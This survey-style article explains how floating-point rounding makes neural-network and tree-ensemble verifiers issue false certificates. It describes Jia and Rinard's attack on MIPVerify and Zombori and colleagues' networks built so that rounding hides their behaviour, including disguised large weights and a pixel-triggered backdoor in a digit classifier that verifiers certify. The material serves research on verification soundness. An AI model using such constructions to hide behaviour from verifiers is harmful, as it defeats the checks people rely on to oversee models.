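# Floating-point soundness of verifiers for neural networks and tree ensembles

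## What a verifier proves and how computers round

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a machine-learning model has a stated property on every input in a region. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A verifier returns a certificate (the claim that the property holds throughout the region), a counterexample (an input in the region where the property fails), or no answer. Much of the interest in verifiers comes from safety-critical uses such as aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers must argue that certain wrong outputs cannot occur.

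Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the software that runs the model uses numbers of limited precision and rounds the result of almost every operation. Its output can therefore differ slightly from the one in the proof. If the difference changes a decision, the certificate does not hold for the software, even though it is correct for real numbers. Neural networks are exposed to rounding error in every layer, because each layer sums many products. Tree ensembles are sets of decision trees whose outputs a program adds or averages. Much of their computation consists of comparing numbers, which involves no rounding. Verifiers for trees may therefore have an advantage, but its size depends on what else the trees and the verifier compute.

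### The verification problem

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) writes a property as an implication: if the input x lies in a set P, then the output f(x) lies in a set Q. The best-known example is local robustness, which means that, for a classifier f, an input c and a radius ε, every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε gets the same label as c. The choice of distance determines the shape of the region. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Euclidean distance, which gives a ball around c. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) uses a hypercube, in which each feature can vary independently.

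A classifier usually computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The label cannot change within the region if the score of c's class stays strictly above every other score, so a verifier can prove robustness by showing that the smallest lead of c's class over any other class in the region is above zero.

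A verifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Soundness alone is easy, since a program that never certifies anything is sound. Murray calls such a certifier "vacuous". Completeness is harder, and Manino and colleagues note that for the most popular network architectures and properties, complete procedures face an NP-complete problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. Many practical verifiers are therefore designed to be sound and to prove as much as they can in the time allowed. The field's annual competition rewards that priority. In the 2026 edition, a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and an incorrect answer lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

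Both words are defined relative to a model. The real-arithmetic model is a function f from real vectors to real vectors, computed without rounding. The deployed model is a different function, f̂, which maps vectors of machine numbers to vectors of machine numbers and depends on the software's precision and order of operations. A verifier can be sound for f but unsound for f̂. A proof about f carries over to f̂ only where the margin is larger than the possible rounding error, which a verifier that works only with f never computes.

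### Floating-point numbers and rounding

A floating-point number is an integer of limited length, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives the binary form as M · 2^(e−p+1), where M is an integer of at most p bits and e is the exponent. Float32 has p = 24, and float64 has p = 53. Descriptions of the storage layout often give 23 and 52 bits instead, because the leading bit of a normal number is always 1 and is not stored. PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Manino and colleagues cite as mainstream machine-learning libraries, typically default to float32, and specialised accelerators may mainly use formats of 16 or even 8 bits.

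The significand has a fixed length, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their magnitude. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2^-23 apart. The gap doubles at every power of two and reaches 2 at 2^24 = 16,777,216, above which float32 cannot represent odd integers.

A region of inputs to the deployed model thus holds finitely many points. Testing every point is feasible when the input is a single number, and Manino and colleagues did this to establish which properties of individual activation functions hold. With several features, there can be too many points to test. Float32 has 2^23, or about 8.4 million, values from 1 up to 2, so six features that each range over that interval give 2^138 combinations.

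The sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, so the computer has to round it to one of them. The IEEE 754 standard, first adopted in 1985, governs this rounding. *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic* (2020) explains that the standard covers number formats, the results of basic operations and comparisons, and rounding modes. For the basic arithmetic operations, the standard requires correct rounding, which means that the result must equal the exact result rounded once. The default mode rounds to the nearest floating-point number and breaks ties by choosing the one whose significand is even. Other modes round down, up, or towards zero.

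Correct rounding gives a simple error bound. If fl(x ∘ y) stands for the computed result of an operation on x and y, then

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one rounded operation. Under rounding to nearest, u is 2^-24 (about 6 × 10^-8) in float32 and 2^-53 (about 1.1 × 10^-16) in float64. The bound assumes that the result does not overflow. If the result of a multiplication or division falls below the format's normal range, the bound must also include a tiny absolute error term.

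Errors of this size can break a property that holds in real arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In real arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in float32 it can. At x = 15 the result is exactly 0.9375. At x ≈ 15.00000286, three float32 steps higher, the denominator should be about 16.00000286, but float32 numbers are spaced further apart just above 16 than just below it, and the sum rounds up to about 16.00000381. The division then returns about 0.93749994, less than the result at 15. SoftSign can therefore be proved monotone in real arithmetic even though the C code that implements it is not.

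Rounding causes larger errors in sums that mix large and small numbers. For example, a program might evaluate 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32 from left to right. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between the neighbouring float32 values 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. The tie rule picks the one with the even significand, here 2^24, so the 1 is lost and subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. Losing a small number when adding it to a much larger one is called absorption. If the program subtracts first, the large terms cancel, and adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The same happens in float64 at 2^53 = 9,007,199,254,740,992.

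| Format | Order of operations | After the first step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 | 2^24 | 0 |
| float32 | (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| float64 | (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 | 2^53 | 0 |
| float64 | (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

Float64 computes the float32 example correctly in either order, but the extra precision only moves the failure to larger numbers. Every step in the table follows the standard. The inexact additions have relative errors just below u, and the subtractions after them are exact. Those subtractions cancel the large terms and leave an error as large as the true answer. The rounding error of a sum therefore depends on the size of the intermediate sums, which can be far larger than the final result.

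Summation order matters because floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). IEEE (2019) states that the input values, the sequence of operations and the destination formats determine the results of the operations its standard specifies, but machine-learning software often does not fix that sequence. *TAO* (2025) lists several reasons why deployed systems give varying results, including processors splitting up and recombining sums, the fusion of separate operations into one, and changes in scheduling. Manino and colleagues add that fast algorithms for convolution, a common type of network layer, produce different outputs depending on the optimisation. They also note that exchange formats such as ONNX do not record enough detail to determine what the machine will compute, so one model file can correspond to many deployed models.

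### Two kinds of model

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The result is max(0, Wz + b). The last layer usually omits the ReLU and returns the scores. The ReLU returns either its input or zero, so it introduces no rounding error, and all of the error comes from the weighted sums. A neuron with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 multiplications and, with the bias, 1,000 additions. Each of these operations may round, and the resulting errors carry into the next layer. The networks in the 2026 competition ran from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

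A decision tree applies a series of threshold comparisons to its input, such as whether feature 3 is at most 0.5. The results lead to a leaf, which stores one value or one value per class. A tree ensemble adds up the leaf values from all its trees. A gradient boosting machine outputs this sum, sometimes after transforming it into probabilities, and a random forest divides it by the number of trees. Since each comparison involves a single feature, the thresholds cut the input space into boxes, and within each box, every tree sends all inputs to a single leaf. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses the fact that there are finitely many boxes and the output is constant on each. The number of boxes can still be very large. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani count up to 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves for B trees of depth d, although many of them are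 impossible. For example, if a leaf in one tree requires x ≤ 0 and a leaf in another requires x > 5, no input reaches both.

### How verifiers search for a proof

Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on a network's values layer by layer. If two inputs of a neuron each lie between 0 and 1 and the neuron subtracts one from the other, the result lies between −1 and 1, and the ReLU output lies between 0 and 1. These bounds contain every possible value but may be too wide, because they ignore relations between neurons. For example, if the two inputs were always equal, the difference would always be 0. Stronger versions carry linear expressions instead of intervals. If the bounds are still inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation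 with branch and bound on graphics processors.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear objective under linear constraints when some variables must be integers. An integer variable can record whether a ReLU passes its input or returns zero, and in a tree it can record the outcome of a comparison. The verifier uses a general-purpose solver to find the smallest margin in the region. If the minimum is above zero, the model is robust there, and if it is below zero, the solver's solution is a counterexample. MILP solvers normally also compute in floating point.

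Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic has a solution. The verifier encodes the model together with the negation of the property. A solution is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists is a certificate. Trees are easy to write as such formulas, and *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* encodes an ensemble's score as nested if-then-else expressions. In principle an SMT solver can work with exact real arithmetic or reproduce floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, but solvers for neural networks have often given up this exactness for speed.

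### Where rounding can break a certificate

Murray says a certifier has to account for rounding in both its own computation and the network's execution. A third source of error is a mismatch between the execution the verifier assumes and the one the user deploys. A toy model can show all three. Its score is s(x) = (2^24 + x) − 2^24, and it outputs "yes" when the score is above zero. In real arithmetic, the score equals x.

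Rounding errors in a verifier's own computation can lead it to certify a false property. For example, the property that s(x) ≥ 1.5 for every x between 1.25 and 2 is false in real arithmetic, since s(1.25) = 1.25. A verifier that propagates bounds in float32 and rounds to nearest adds 1.25 to 2^24, gets 2^24 + 2, and arrives at a lower bound of 2. The upper bound is also 2. Since the lower bound is above 1.5, the verifier certifies the property. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up would have given the range from 0 to 2, which is wide but correct. Exact rational arithmetic also avoids the error, but it is slower. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point to a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of verifiers and their implementation in standard floating-point arithmetic. Some tools address this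 gap. The developers of PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, describe its analysis as sound for floating point when it runs on a CPU.

A verifier that makes no numerical error of its own can still be wrong about the model's execution. In the toy model, with the point 1.25 and the radius 0.75, x runs from 0.5 to 2. The score in real arithmetic is never below 0.5, so the answer is always "yes" and an exact verifier correctly certifies the real-arithmetic model. The float32 model also answers "yes" at 1.25, where it computes a score of 2, but at x = 1 it computes 0 and answers "no". The exact verifier misses this counterexample because its proof is about the real-arithmetic model, not the float32 one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports efficient searches for inputs that show two real verifiers to be unsound.

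Even if a verifier models rounding, its guarantee may not hold if the model is run with a different number format or order of operations from the ones the verifier assumes. For example, a verifier that assumes float64 would correctly certify the toy model on the region from 0.5 to 2, where float64 scores never reach zero. But if the user runs the model in float32, x = 1 is still a counterexample. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani state that VoTE, their verifier for tree ensembles, must also use the same precision and prediction function as the software it checks. They chose to use 32-bit numbers and divide after summing the trees' values, to match scikit-learn and CatBoost, and they warn that other libraries may use 64 bits or divide each tree's value before adding.

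The organisers of the 2026 competition had to settle on one execution to judge counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report that they ran every submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes model files, on a CPU. An input that violated the property in that run could overturn another tool's certificate. An input that came within 10^-4 of a violation still earned full points for the tool that found it, but could not count against a tool that had certified the property. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes verdicts reproducible, but it cannot define validity for every implementation when inputs are very close to a decision boundary.

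## Finding falsely certified inputs for an ordinary trained network

In a trained image classifier, rounding errors are usually far smaller than the margin, so most certificates remain valid. An attacker who cannot change the network can still look for inputs whose margin is so small that rounding determines the label, by moving an input to the edge of what the verifier will certify.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard described an attack of this kind in their 2020 paper *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* and presented it at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2021. Other researchers had already seen verifiers occasionally give wrong answers on large benchmarks, but Murray credits Jia and Rinard with first showing that rounding in a network's execution leads complete verifiers to issue false certificates.

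### The attack on MIPVerify

Jia and Rinard targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes ReLU networks as MILPs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) introduced it in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and used it on a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, letting each pixel vary by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and a certificate for all the others. A complete verifier has to certify every region where the smallest margin is even slightly above zero, so it cannot leave room for rounding error. MIPVerify's solver, Gurobi, also computes in float64, while the networks that Jia and Rinard attacked run in float32.

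The attack starts from a test image that MIPVerify certifies and has three steps.

1. The attacker dims the image by multiplying every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1. A binary search finds two factors less than 10^-7 apart such that MIPVerify certifies the brighter image and refuses the darker one. The brighter image, x₀, is barely certified.
2. The attacker looks for the worst point in the region around x₀. MIPVerify returns an image whenever it disproves a property, so the attacker asks it to prove a stricter one, namely that the margin stays above some threshold τ. Another binary search narrows down, to within 10^-7, the value of τ at which the answer changes. The image that MIPVerify returns just past that value, x₁, has almost the smallest margin in the region.
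3. The attacker runs x₁ through the deployed network and adds random noise of at most 2 × 10^-7 to one patch of pixels at a time. Any pixel that leaves the region goes back to its edge. The attacker keeps a change if it lowers the margin, and makes up to 1,000 passes over the image. If the margin drops below zero, the network has changed its label and the certificate for x₀ is false.

Random noise works because each small change to the image in effect produces a new random set of rounding errors, and the attacker can keep the changes whose errors help the attack. Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to 10^-6 and recorded the network's scores. No ReLU switched on or off, so the scores would have changed linearly in real arithmetic, but the computed scores jumped about irregularly.

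The attacker must also show that the final image lies in the region. Jia and Rinard measured distance as the largest change to any pixel, which takes only subtractions and comparisons, so rounding errors cannot build up. They checked the distance against the limit in both float32 and float64.

### Why barely certified images exist

The first step requires an image whose certificate only just holds. For a class t, let f(x) be the smallest margin of t over all images in the region around x. An error-free verifier would certify x for class t exactly when f(x) > 0.

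In real arithmetic, a ReLU network is a continuous function. If x moves slightly, the region around it moves slightly too, and the smallest margin in it cannot jump. So f is continuous as well. Now take one image that the network robustly classifies as t, where f is positive, and another that it assigns to a different class, where f is negative. On the straight line between them, f takes every value in between. For any E > 0, however small, some image on the line therefore satisfies

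0 < f(x₀) < E.

Jia and Rinard prove this with the Poincaré–Miranda theorem, a generalisation of the intermediate value theorem, although the intermediate value theorem itself is enough along a single line. The result holds for any continuous network that has at least one robust input of class t and does not assign every input to t. More robust training can change which images are affected, but it cannot eliminate them.

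The theorem does not guarantee that a barely certified image looks natural. Dimming a test image along the line to a completely black one usually finds a barely certified image that is still recognisable. This works if the verifier does not certify the black image for the same class.

### Results on five implementations

Jia and Rinard trained two networks to resist perturbations, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR10. Each had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The MNIST network was provably robust on 94.63% of the images at a radius of 0.1, and the CIFAR10 network on 44.73% at a radius of 2/255. MIPVerify was too slow for a large benchmark, so they drew 32 certified test images at random from each dataset. They attacked each image under five convolution implementations available in PyTorch and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases.

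| Implementation of convolution | Processor | MNIST successes (of 32) | CIFAR10 successes (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch default | CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication | GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication (cuDNN library) | GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd (cuDNN library) | GPU | 7 | 25 |

The five implementations round differently, so the attacker must know which one the target uses and run the third step against it. Some dimmed images still yielded counterexamples for all five.

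The attack succeeded in half of the Winograd cases and in about a fifth of the others. Winograd convolution saves multiplications by computing combinations of inputs that later cancel. For example, take four inputs d₀ to d₃ and a kernel (the small set of weights that a convolution slides along its input) with values g₀, g₁ and g₂. The first output should be d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. The direct method uses six multiplications for the first two outputs, and Winograd's uses four. It obtains the first output as the sum of

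m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀,
m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2,
m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2.

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term d₂g₀ with both signs, so it cancels in real arithmetic. In floating point, the computer rounds m₁, m₂ and m₃ with that term included, and those rounding errors remain after the term cancels. *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* (Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) proves that the worst-case error grows at least exponentially with the size of the block the method handles at once. Software therefore usually cuts the input into small tiles, as *Winograd Convolution for DNNs* (2019) notes. Larger rounding errors help the attacker because the noise in the third step can then overcome a larger remaining margin.

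Jia and Rinard trace the 238 failures to the second step. In some cases the solver ran out of time before it got close to the worst point, and in others the deployed network's arithmetic differed enough from the verifier's to give x₁ a larger margin than expected. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where x₁ had a margin below 8.3 × 10^-7 on the deployed network, and in 18 of these the margin was already negative before the attacker added any noise. The largest margin at which the attack succeeded was 3.2 × 10^-4, while the largest margin in any case was 3.7. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the certificate holds for the deployed network, because the attacker may have started from a poor x₁.

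The attack dimmed every image until its certificate was about to fail and did not test the certificates of the original images, so the success rate of about 26% does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's certificates are false. The experiment also does not separate the network's rounding errors from the verifier's. When Jia and Rinard chose where to begin the second search, they allowed for an error of 3 × 10^-6 in MIPVerify itself, 30 times the gap that the search was meant to reach.

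### Unaltered images

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, objected that a dimmed image is a synthetic input and that the counterexample lies outside the certified radius of the original image. They kept the test images unchanged and adjusted the radius. Starting from an MNIST image, they moved towards the decision boundary in steps of 10^-5 until the network changed its label. They then measured the Euclidean distance covered and tested whether a verifier would certify exactly that radius. Certification is always wrong here, because the attack has already found a counterexample at that distance.

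A MILP verifier that also uses Gurobi certified 1,531 of 9,671 such images, or 15.83%, for a network with 100 hidden neurons and no unusual constraints on its weights. β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation, certified 53 of 2,078, or 2.6%, but for an unusual network with a single hidden neuron and only positive hidden-layer weights. Jin and colleagues computed the distances for both tests in floating point, so some counterexamples may lie slightly outside the radius in exact arithmetic. Murray attributes these results to rounding in the certifier's computation rather than in the network's execution.

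### Whether slack absorbs rounding

The attack on MIPVerify is less effective against incomplete verifiers, which often underestimate how robust a network is. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose bounds may be looser than necessary, on their MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the dimmed versions. They obtained false certificates from CROWN only by constructing a network for the purpose.

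Murray tested whether such slack is enough to absorb rounding in general. His target was a Lipschitz-based certifier, which relies on a constant L such that, in real arithmetic, moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most L·r. If m(x) is the margin at x, the certifier accepts x at radius ε when

m(x) > L·ε.

The constant is the product of bounds on how much each layer can stretch its input. It usually overestimates how quickly the margin can fall, so the certifier refuses to certify many robust inputs. Tobler and colleagues had built this certifier to compute in exact rational arithmetic and had formally verified it. Any false certificate therefore had to come from the network's execution, which avoids the ambiguity in the MIPVerify experiment.

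The models were classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Murray's continuous search allowed any float32 values as pixels and did not fix the radius. It used DeepFool, a standard attack, to cross the decision boundary from a test image, then bisected the line back towards that image. It looked for two points that the float32 network labelled differently, so close to the boundary that the certifier accepted the first at a radius that included the second. The search then moved outwards to make the radius as large as possible. Murray stopped after finding 30 pairs for each model and confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. They were larger in float16, a 16-bit format, at 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3, and smaller in float64, at 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15. In each format, the radii were roughly one to fifty times the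 unit roundoff.

The slack does not help at these radii because it shrinks with the radius, while the rounding error does not. Suppose that the margin can actually fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, that the certifier assumes L = 10, and that the rounding error is 10^-6. At a radius of 0.3, the certifier requires a margin of 3 when 0.3 would be enough, and the excess of 2.7 is far larger than the error. At a radius of 10^-8, the excess is only 9 × 10^-8, less than a tenth of the error. A larger L only moves the problem to a smaller radius.

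Murray's grid search looked for ordinary images that refute the certificates of test images at the radii people actually use, which were 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 in Euclidean distance for the three models. Both the test image and the counterexample had to have 8-bit pixels, meaning values of k/255 for a whole number k. For each of the more than 22,000 certified test images, the search followed the network's gradient towards a lower margin for 200 steps, with five restarts, and rounded each step to the nearest permitted image. It found no counterexample on any of the three naturally trained models.

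The search could have missed some, but there is a good reason to expect few. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors at x and at the second image x′ must together exceed

(m(x) − L·ε) + (L·ε − the real fall in margin from x to x′),

where m(x) is the margin that the float32 network computes. The first bracket is the amount by which x passed the check, and the second is the slack in the check itself. At the standard radii, most certified test images pass with plenty to spare.

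The practical risk depends largely on what the attacker can choose. Jia and Rinard tuned the image at a fixed radius, Jin and colleagues tuned the radius for a fixed image, and Murray tuned both in his continuous search. His grid search, which started from fixed images and fixed radii, found no falsely certified inputs. Certifying a test set at a standard radius is much like the grid search. A service that certifies whatever its users submit is more exposed, because an attacker can choose the image.

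An attacker also needs a way to pass floating-point values directly to the network, because 8-bit images are too coarse for such small changes. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.0039, in some pixel, which is roughly 2,000 times the largest float32 radius in the continuous search. Saving an image with 8 bits per channel would also remove noise of 2 × 10^-7. Some datasets already use floating-point inputs. Murray points out that the measurements in HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, do not lie on a grid.

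### Leaving a safety margin

Jia and Rinard consider two ways to leave room for such small errors and reject both as guarantees. A user could verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, or require the margin to stay above a small threshold instead of above zero.

A larger radius makes the verifier check more inputs, but rounding errors affect the output. If the scores are nearly flat around an image, the margin can be tiny throughout both the larger and the smaller region, so the extra radius does not help. Even a large margin can fail, as the toy model with score (2^24 + x) − 2^24 shows. Widening its region from 0.5–2 to 0.25–2.25 leaves the real-arithmetic score positive everywhere, so an exact verifier still certifies it despite the float32 counterexample at x = 1. Requiring a score above 0.001 does not help either, since the smallest real score in the original region is 0.5.

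For ordinary networks, a threshold on the margin would probably work. No attack in the MIPVerify experiment succeeded from a starting margin above 3.2 × 10^-4, so a threshold of 0.001 would most likely have denied certificates to the dimmed images behind all 82 successful attacks. But that figure comes from one attack on two small networks, and it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10^7 changes no label but makes the margins and rounding errors 10^7 times larger. Jia and Rinard warn that an adversary may be able to rescale a network in this way. They add that the gap between the claimed and true radius can be much larger for some networks. They also cite reports that MIPVerify returned "not a number" on networks with some of their weights removed.

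Jin and colleagues also conclude that subtracting a fixed amount from a certified radius is not always enough. The error depends on the number of features and operations, and they report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with counterexamples even after subtracting 0.1. In one of their constructed cases, the error in the radius reaches about 1,000, but the inputs are around 3 × 10^9 and the radius exceeds 10^16. Reducing that radius by a small percentage would have covered the error, though nothing guarantees that the same percentage is enough for another model.

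A threshold gives a guarantee only if someone has proved that it exceeds the largest possible rounding error in the region, for both the verifier and the deployed network. Jia and Rinard call finding a tight bound on this error "extremely challenging". Without a proven bound, the user is assuming that the network's rounding errors are small. Murray made this assumption fail by changing only the biases of his three models, which produced false certificates for ordinary 8-bit test images at the standard radii.

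## Networks built so that rounding hides their behaviour

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard describe a setting where someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted model, and an attacker chooses the model's architecture and weights. The attacker can pick weights for which the verifier's arithmetic and the deployed network's arithmetic give very different answers, and so does not have to search for an input with a tiny margin.

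### A switch made from two large weights

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small network for which MIPVerify issues a false certificate. The network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and returns two scores, y₁ and y₂, the higher of which determines the class. The attack uses four neurons, with a very large weight ω and a slope σ below −2 chosen by the attacker.

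| Neuron | Formula | Output if x ≤ 0.5 | Output if x > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, x − 0.5) | 0 | x − 0.5 |
| B | max(0, 1 + σA) | 1 | less than 1 |
| K | constant | 1 | 1 |
| C | max(0, ωB − ωK + 1) | 1 | 0 |

The scores are y₁ = C and y₂ = 1 − 2C, so the network predicts the first class when C is 1 and the second when C is 0.

Up to x = 0.5, B equals 1, so the two large terms in C cancel and leave only the bias of 1. Above 0.5, B falls slightly below 1, and ω magnifies the difference enough to outweigh the bias. With ω = 2^54 and σ = −3, for example, B is 3 × 2^-53 below 1 at the first float64 number above 0.5. The input to C is then 1 − 6 = −5 and the ReLU returns 0, so C drops from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring float64 numbers.

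In float64, the result for x ≤ 0.5 depends on when the computer adds the bias. The deployed network adds it last and computes (ω − ω) + 1 = 1, which is correct. A program that starts by adding the bias to ω computes (ω + 1) − ω, which gives 0 because ω + 1 rounds to ω. C is then 0 for every x, so y₁ is always 0, y₂ is always 1, and the second class appears to win everywhere. The same cancellation can occur in a tree ensemble that contains a large leaf value and its negative.

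MIPVerify passes its constraints to a general-purpose solver, whose internal and often proprietary methods determine the order of the calculations. Before the main search, MIPVerify also computes bounds on the input of each ReLU and replaces the neuron with the constant 0 if the upper bound is zero or less. The highest value C's input can reach is ω − ω + 1, so if absorption turns this bound into 0, MIPVerify removes C from the problem. Zombori and colleagues do not trace the error to a particular step, but this one would be enough to produce it.

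The deployed network gives the same labels as the real-arithmetic model, so the certificate is false for both. The error lies entirely in the verifier's computation. The attack works only if the deployed network adds the bias last. The attacker can often arrange this because the verifier checks the network's structure and weights but not the order in which software adds the terms. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any other fixed order in a similar way. Later attacks use the deployment environment as the trigger.

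To test the network, they used MIPVerify to check whether any input within a distance of 1 from x = 0.75 gets a different label. This region covers every valid input, and the correct answer is yes, since every x up to 0.5 belongs to the other class. They drew 500 values of σ between −15 and −2 and combined each with 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70. MIPVerify found no counterexample for any of the 8,500 combinations, whether it used the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK.

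This attack builds a switch with two clearly separate positions into the network, and a single rounding error determines which position the verifier computes. Unlike nudging an image over a decision boundary, it does not require two scores to be nearly equal. Half of the input range consists of counterexamples, so no search is necessary. Requiring a minimum margin does not help, because the verifier computes a lead of 1 for the second class throughout the region, far above the threshold of 0.001 that would probably have stopped the nudging attack on MIPVerify.

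### Hiding the large weights

Anyone who inspects the weights can easily spot the switch. Its large weight is at least 2^54 (about 1.8 × 10^16), and K's constant input of zero is also unusual. Zombori and colleagues therefore built a less conspicuous version.

They replaced each large weight with a chain of ordinary ones. A signal that passes through n layers is multiplied by n weights, so the product can be very large even if each weight is small. Reaching 2^54 requires a typical weight of about 6.5 with 20 layers, or about 2.1 with 50. They drew the weights at random around such a value and set the last weight in each chain so that the two products equalled ω and −ω. The products must match exactly after rounding, and at least 70% of the first attempts achieved this. K's zero input can come from another neuron that outputs zero for every valid x, such as max(0, x − 2).

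When ω was above 2^54, MIPVerify falsely certified every disguised network, whichever of the three solvers it used. At 2^54, the smallest value tested, it falsely certified between 92.3% and 98.7% of the networks with all three solvers, depending on the number of layers and the range of σ. For each remaining network, at least one solver found a counterexample.

Zombori and colleagues do not claim that the disguise is undetectable, and they expect an arms race between people who hide such structures and people who look for them. For example, the chains contain only positive weights, which could reveal them, although an attacker could add negative weights that lead to neurons with no effect on the output.

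### A backdoor in a digit classifier

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zombori and colleagues used the switch to add a backdoor to an MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues had used to evaluate MIPVerify. The trigger is a value above 0.05 in the top-left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image. They changed neuron A to output 0 when the trigger is present, which makes B and C output 1.

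The switch chooses between two versions of the classifier's ten scores:

1. The original network computes its scores, and the attacker adds 1,000 to each to make them all positive.
2. A new layer holds two copies of the scores, one in the original order and one shifted by a position, so that the score for 3 becomes the score for 4.
3. The switch subtracts 2,000 from every score in one copy. The scores become negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Without the trigger this removes the shifted copy, and with the trigger it removes the original.
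4. The last layer adds the two copies, which leaves only the one that the switch did not remove.

The network therefore behaves normally on ordinary images, but when the trigger is present it classifies a 3 as a 4 and a 9 as a 0. An attacker could choose any other behaviour instead of this shift.

At a radius of 0.1, MIPVerify with Gurobi reported counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network. The correct figure is 100%, because an attacker can activate the backdoor in any image by brightening one pixel by slightly more than 0.05. Every certificate MIPVerify issued for this network was therefore false. Saving images with 8 bits per channel does not protect against this attack, since the pixel value 13/255, or about 0.051, is enough to trigger it.

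Heuristic attacks, which search for counterexamples without trying to prove that none exist, did find this backdoor. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradient, succeeded on more than 30% of the images because the original classifier's gradient happened to point towards a brighter top-left pixel. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a random point, succeeded on more than 90% because a random image almost always contains the trigger.

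Zombori and colleagues also used a more complicated trigger, a 3 × 3 patch in which about half of the pixels had to be above 0.05 and the rest below it. Random images rarely match this pattern, and the gradient is unlikely to lead to it, so the success rates of both attacks fell below 3%, the same as for the original network. Testing is therefore not a dependable substitute for a sound verifier.

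### Other verifiers

Zombori and colleagues also ran four other verifiers on their networks, with no tuning and only minimal changes to the software. They describe these results as preliminary.

| Verifier | Small network | Digit classifier with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Found the counterexample | Not tested |
| Neurify | False certificate at radii above about 0.85 | Certified all 1,000 images |
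| nnenum | False certificate after a small change to the network | Certified 180 of 980 images |
| RefinePoly | Not tested | Certified 33 of 980 images |

Neurify's result on the digit classifier may partly reflect a software fault, because some of its bounds were infinite or "not a number". RefinePoly's 33 false certificates are more striking because it combines a MILP solver with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method whose developers claim that it is sound for floating-point operations. RefinePoly certified 928 of the 980 images for the original classifier, but only those 33 after the backdoor was added.

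ReluVal, which propagates intervals, handled the small network correctly in every setting. However, to allow for rounding, it widens its intervals by a fixed constant regardless of how large the numbers are. Zombori and colleagues think someone could probably design a network to exploit this.

### Perturbing the weights

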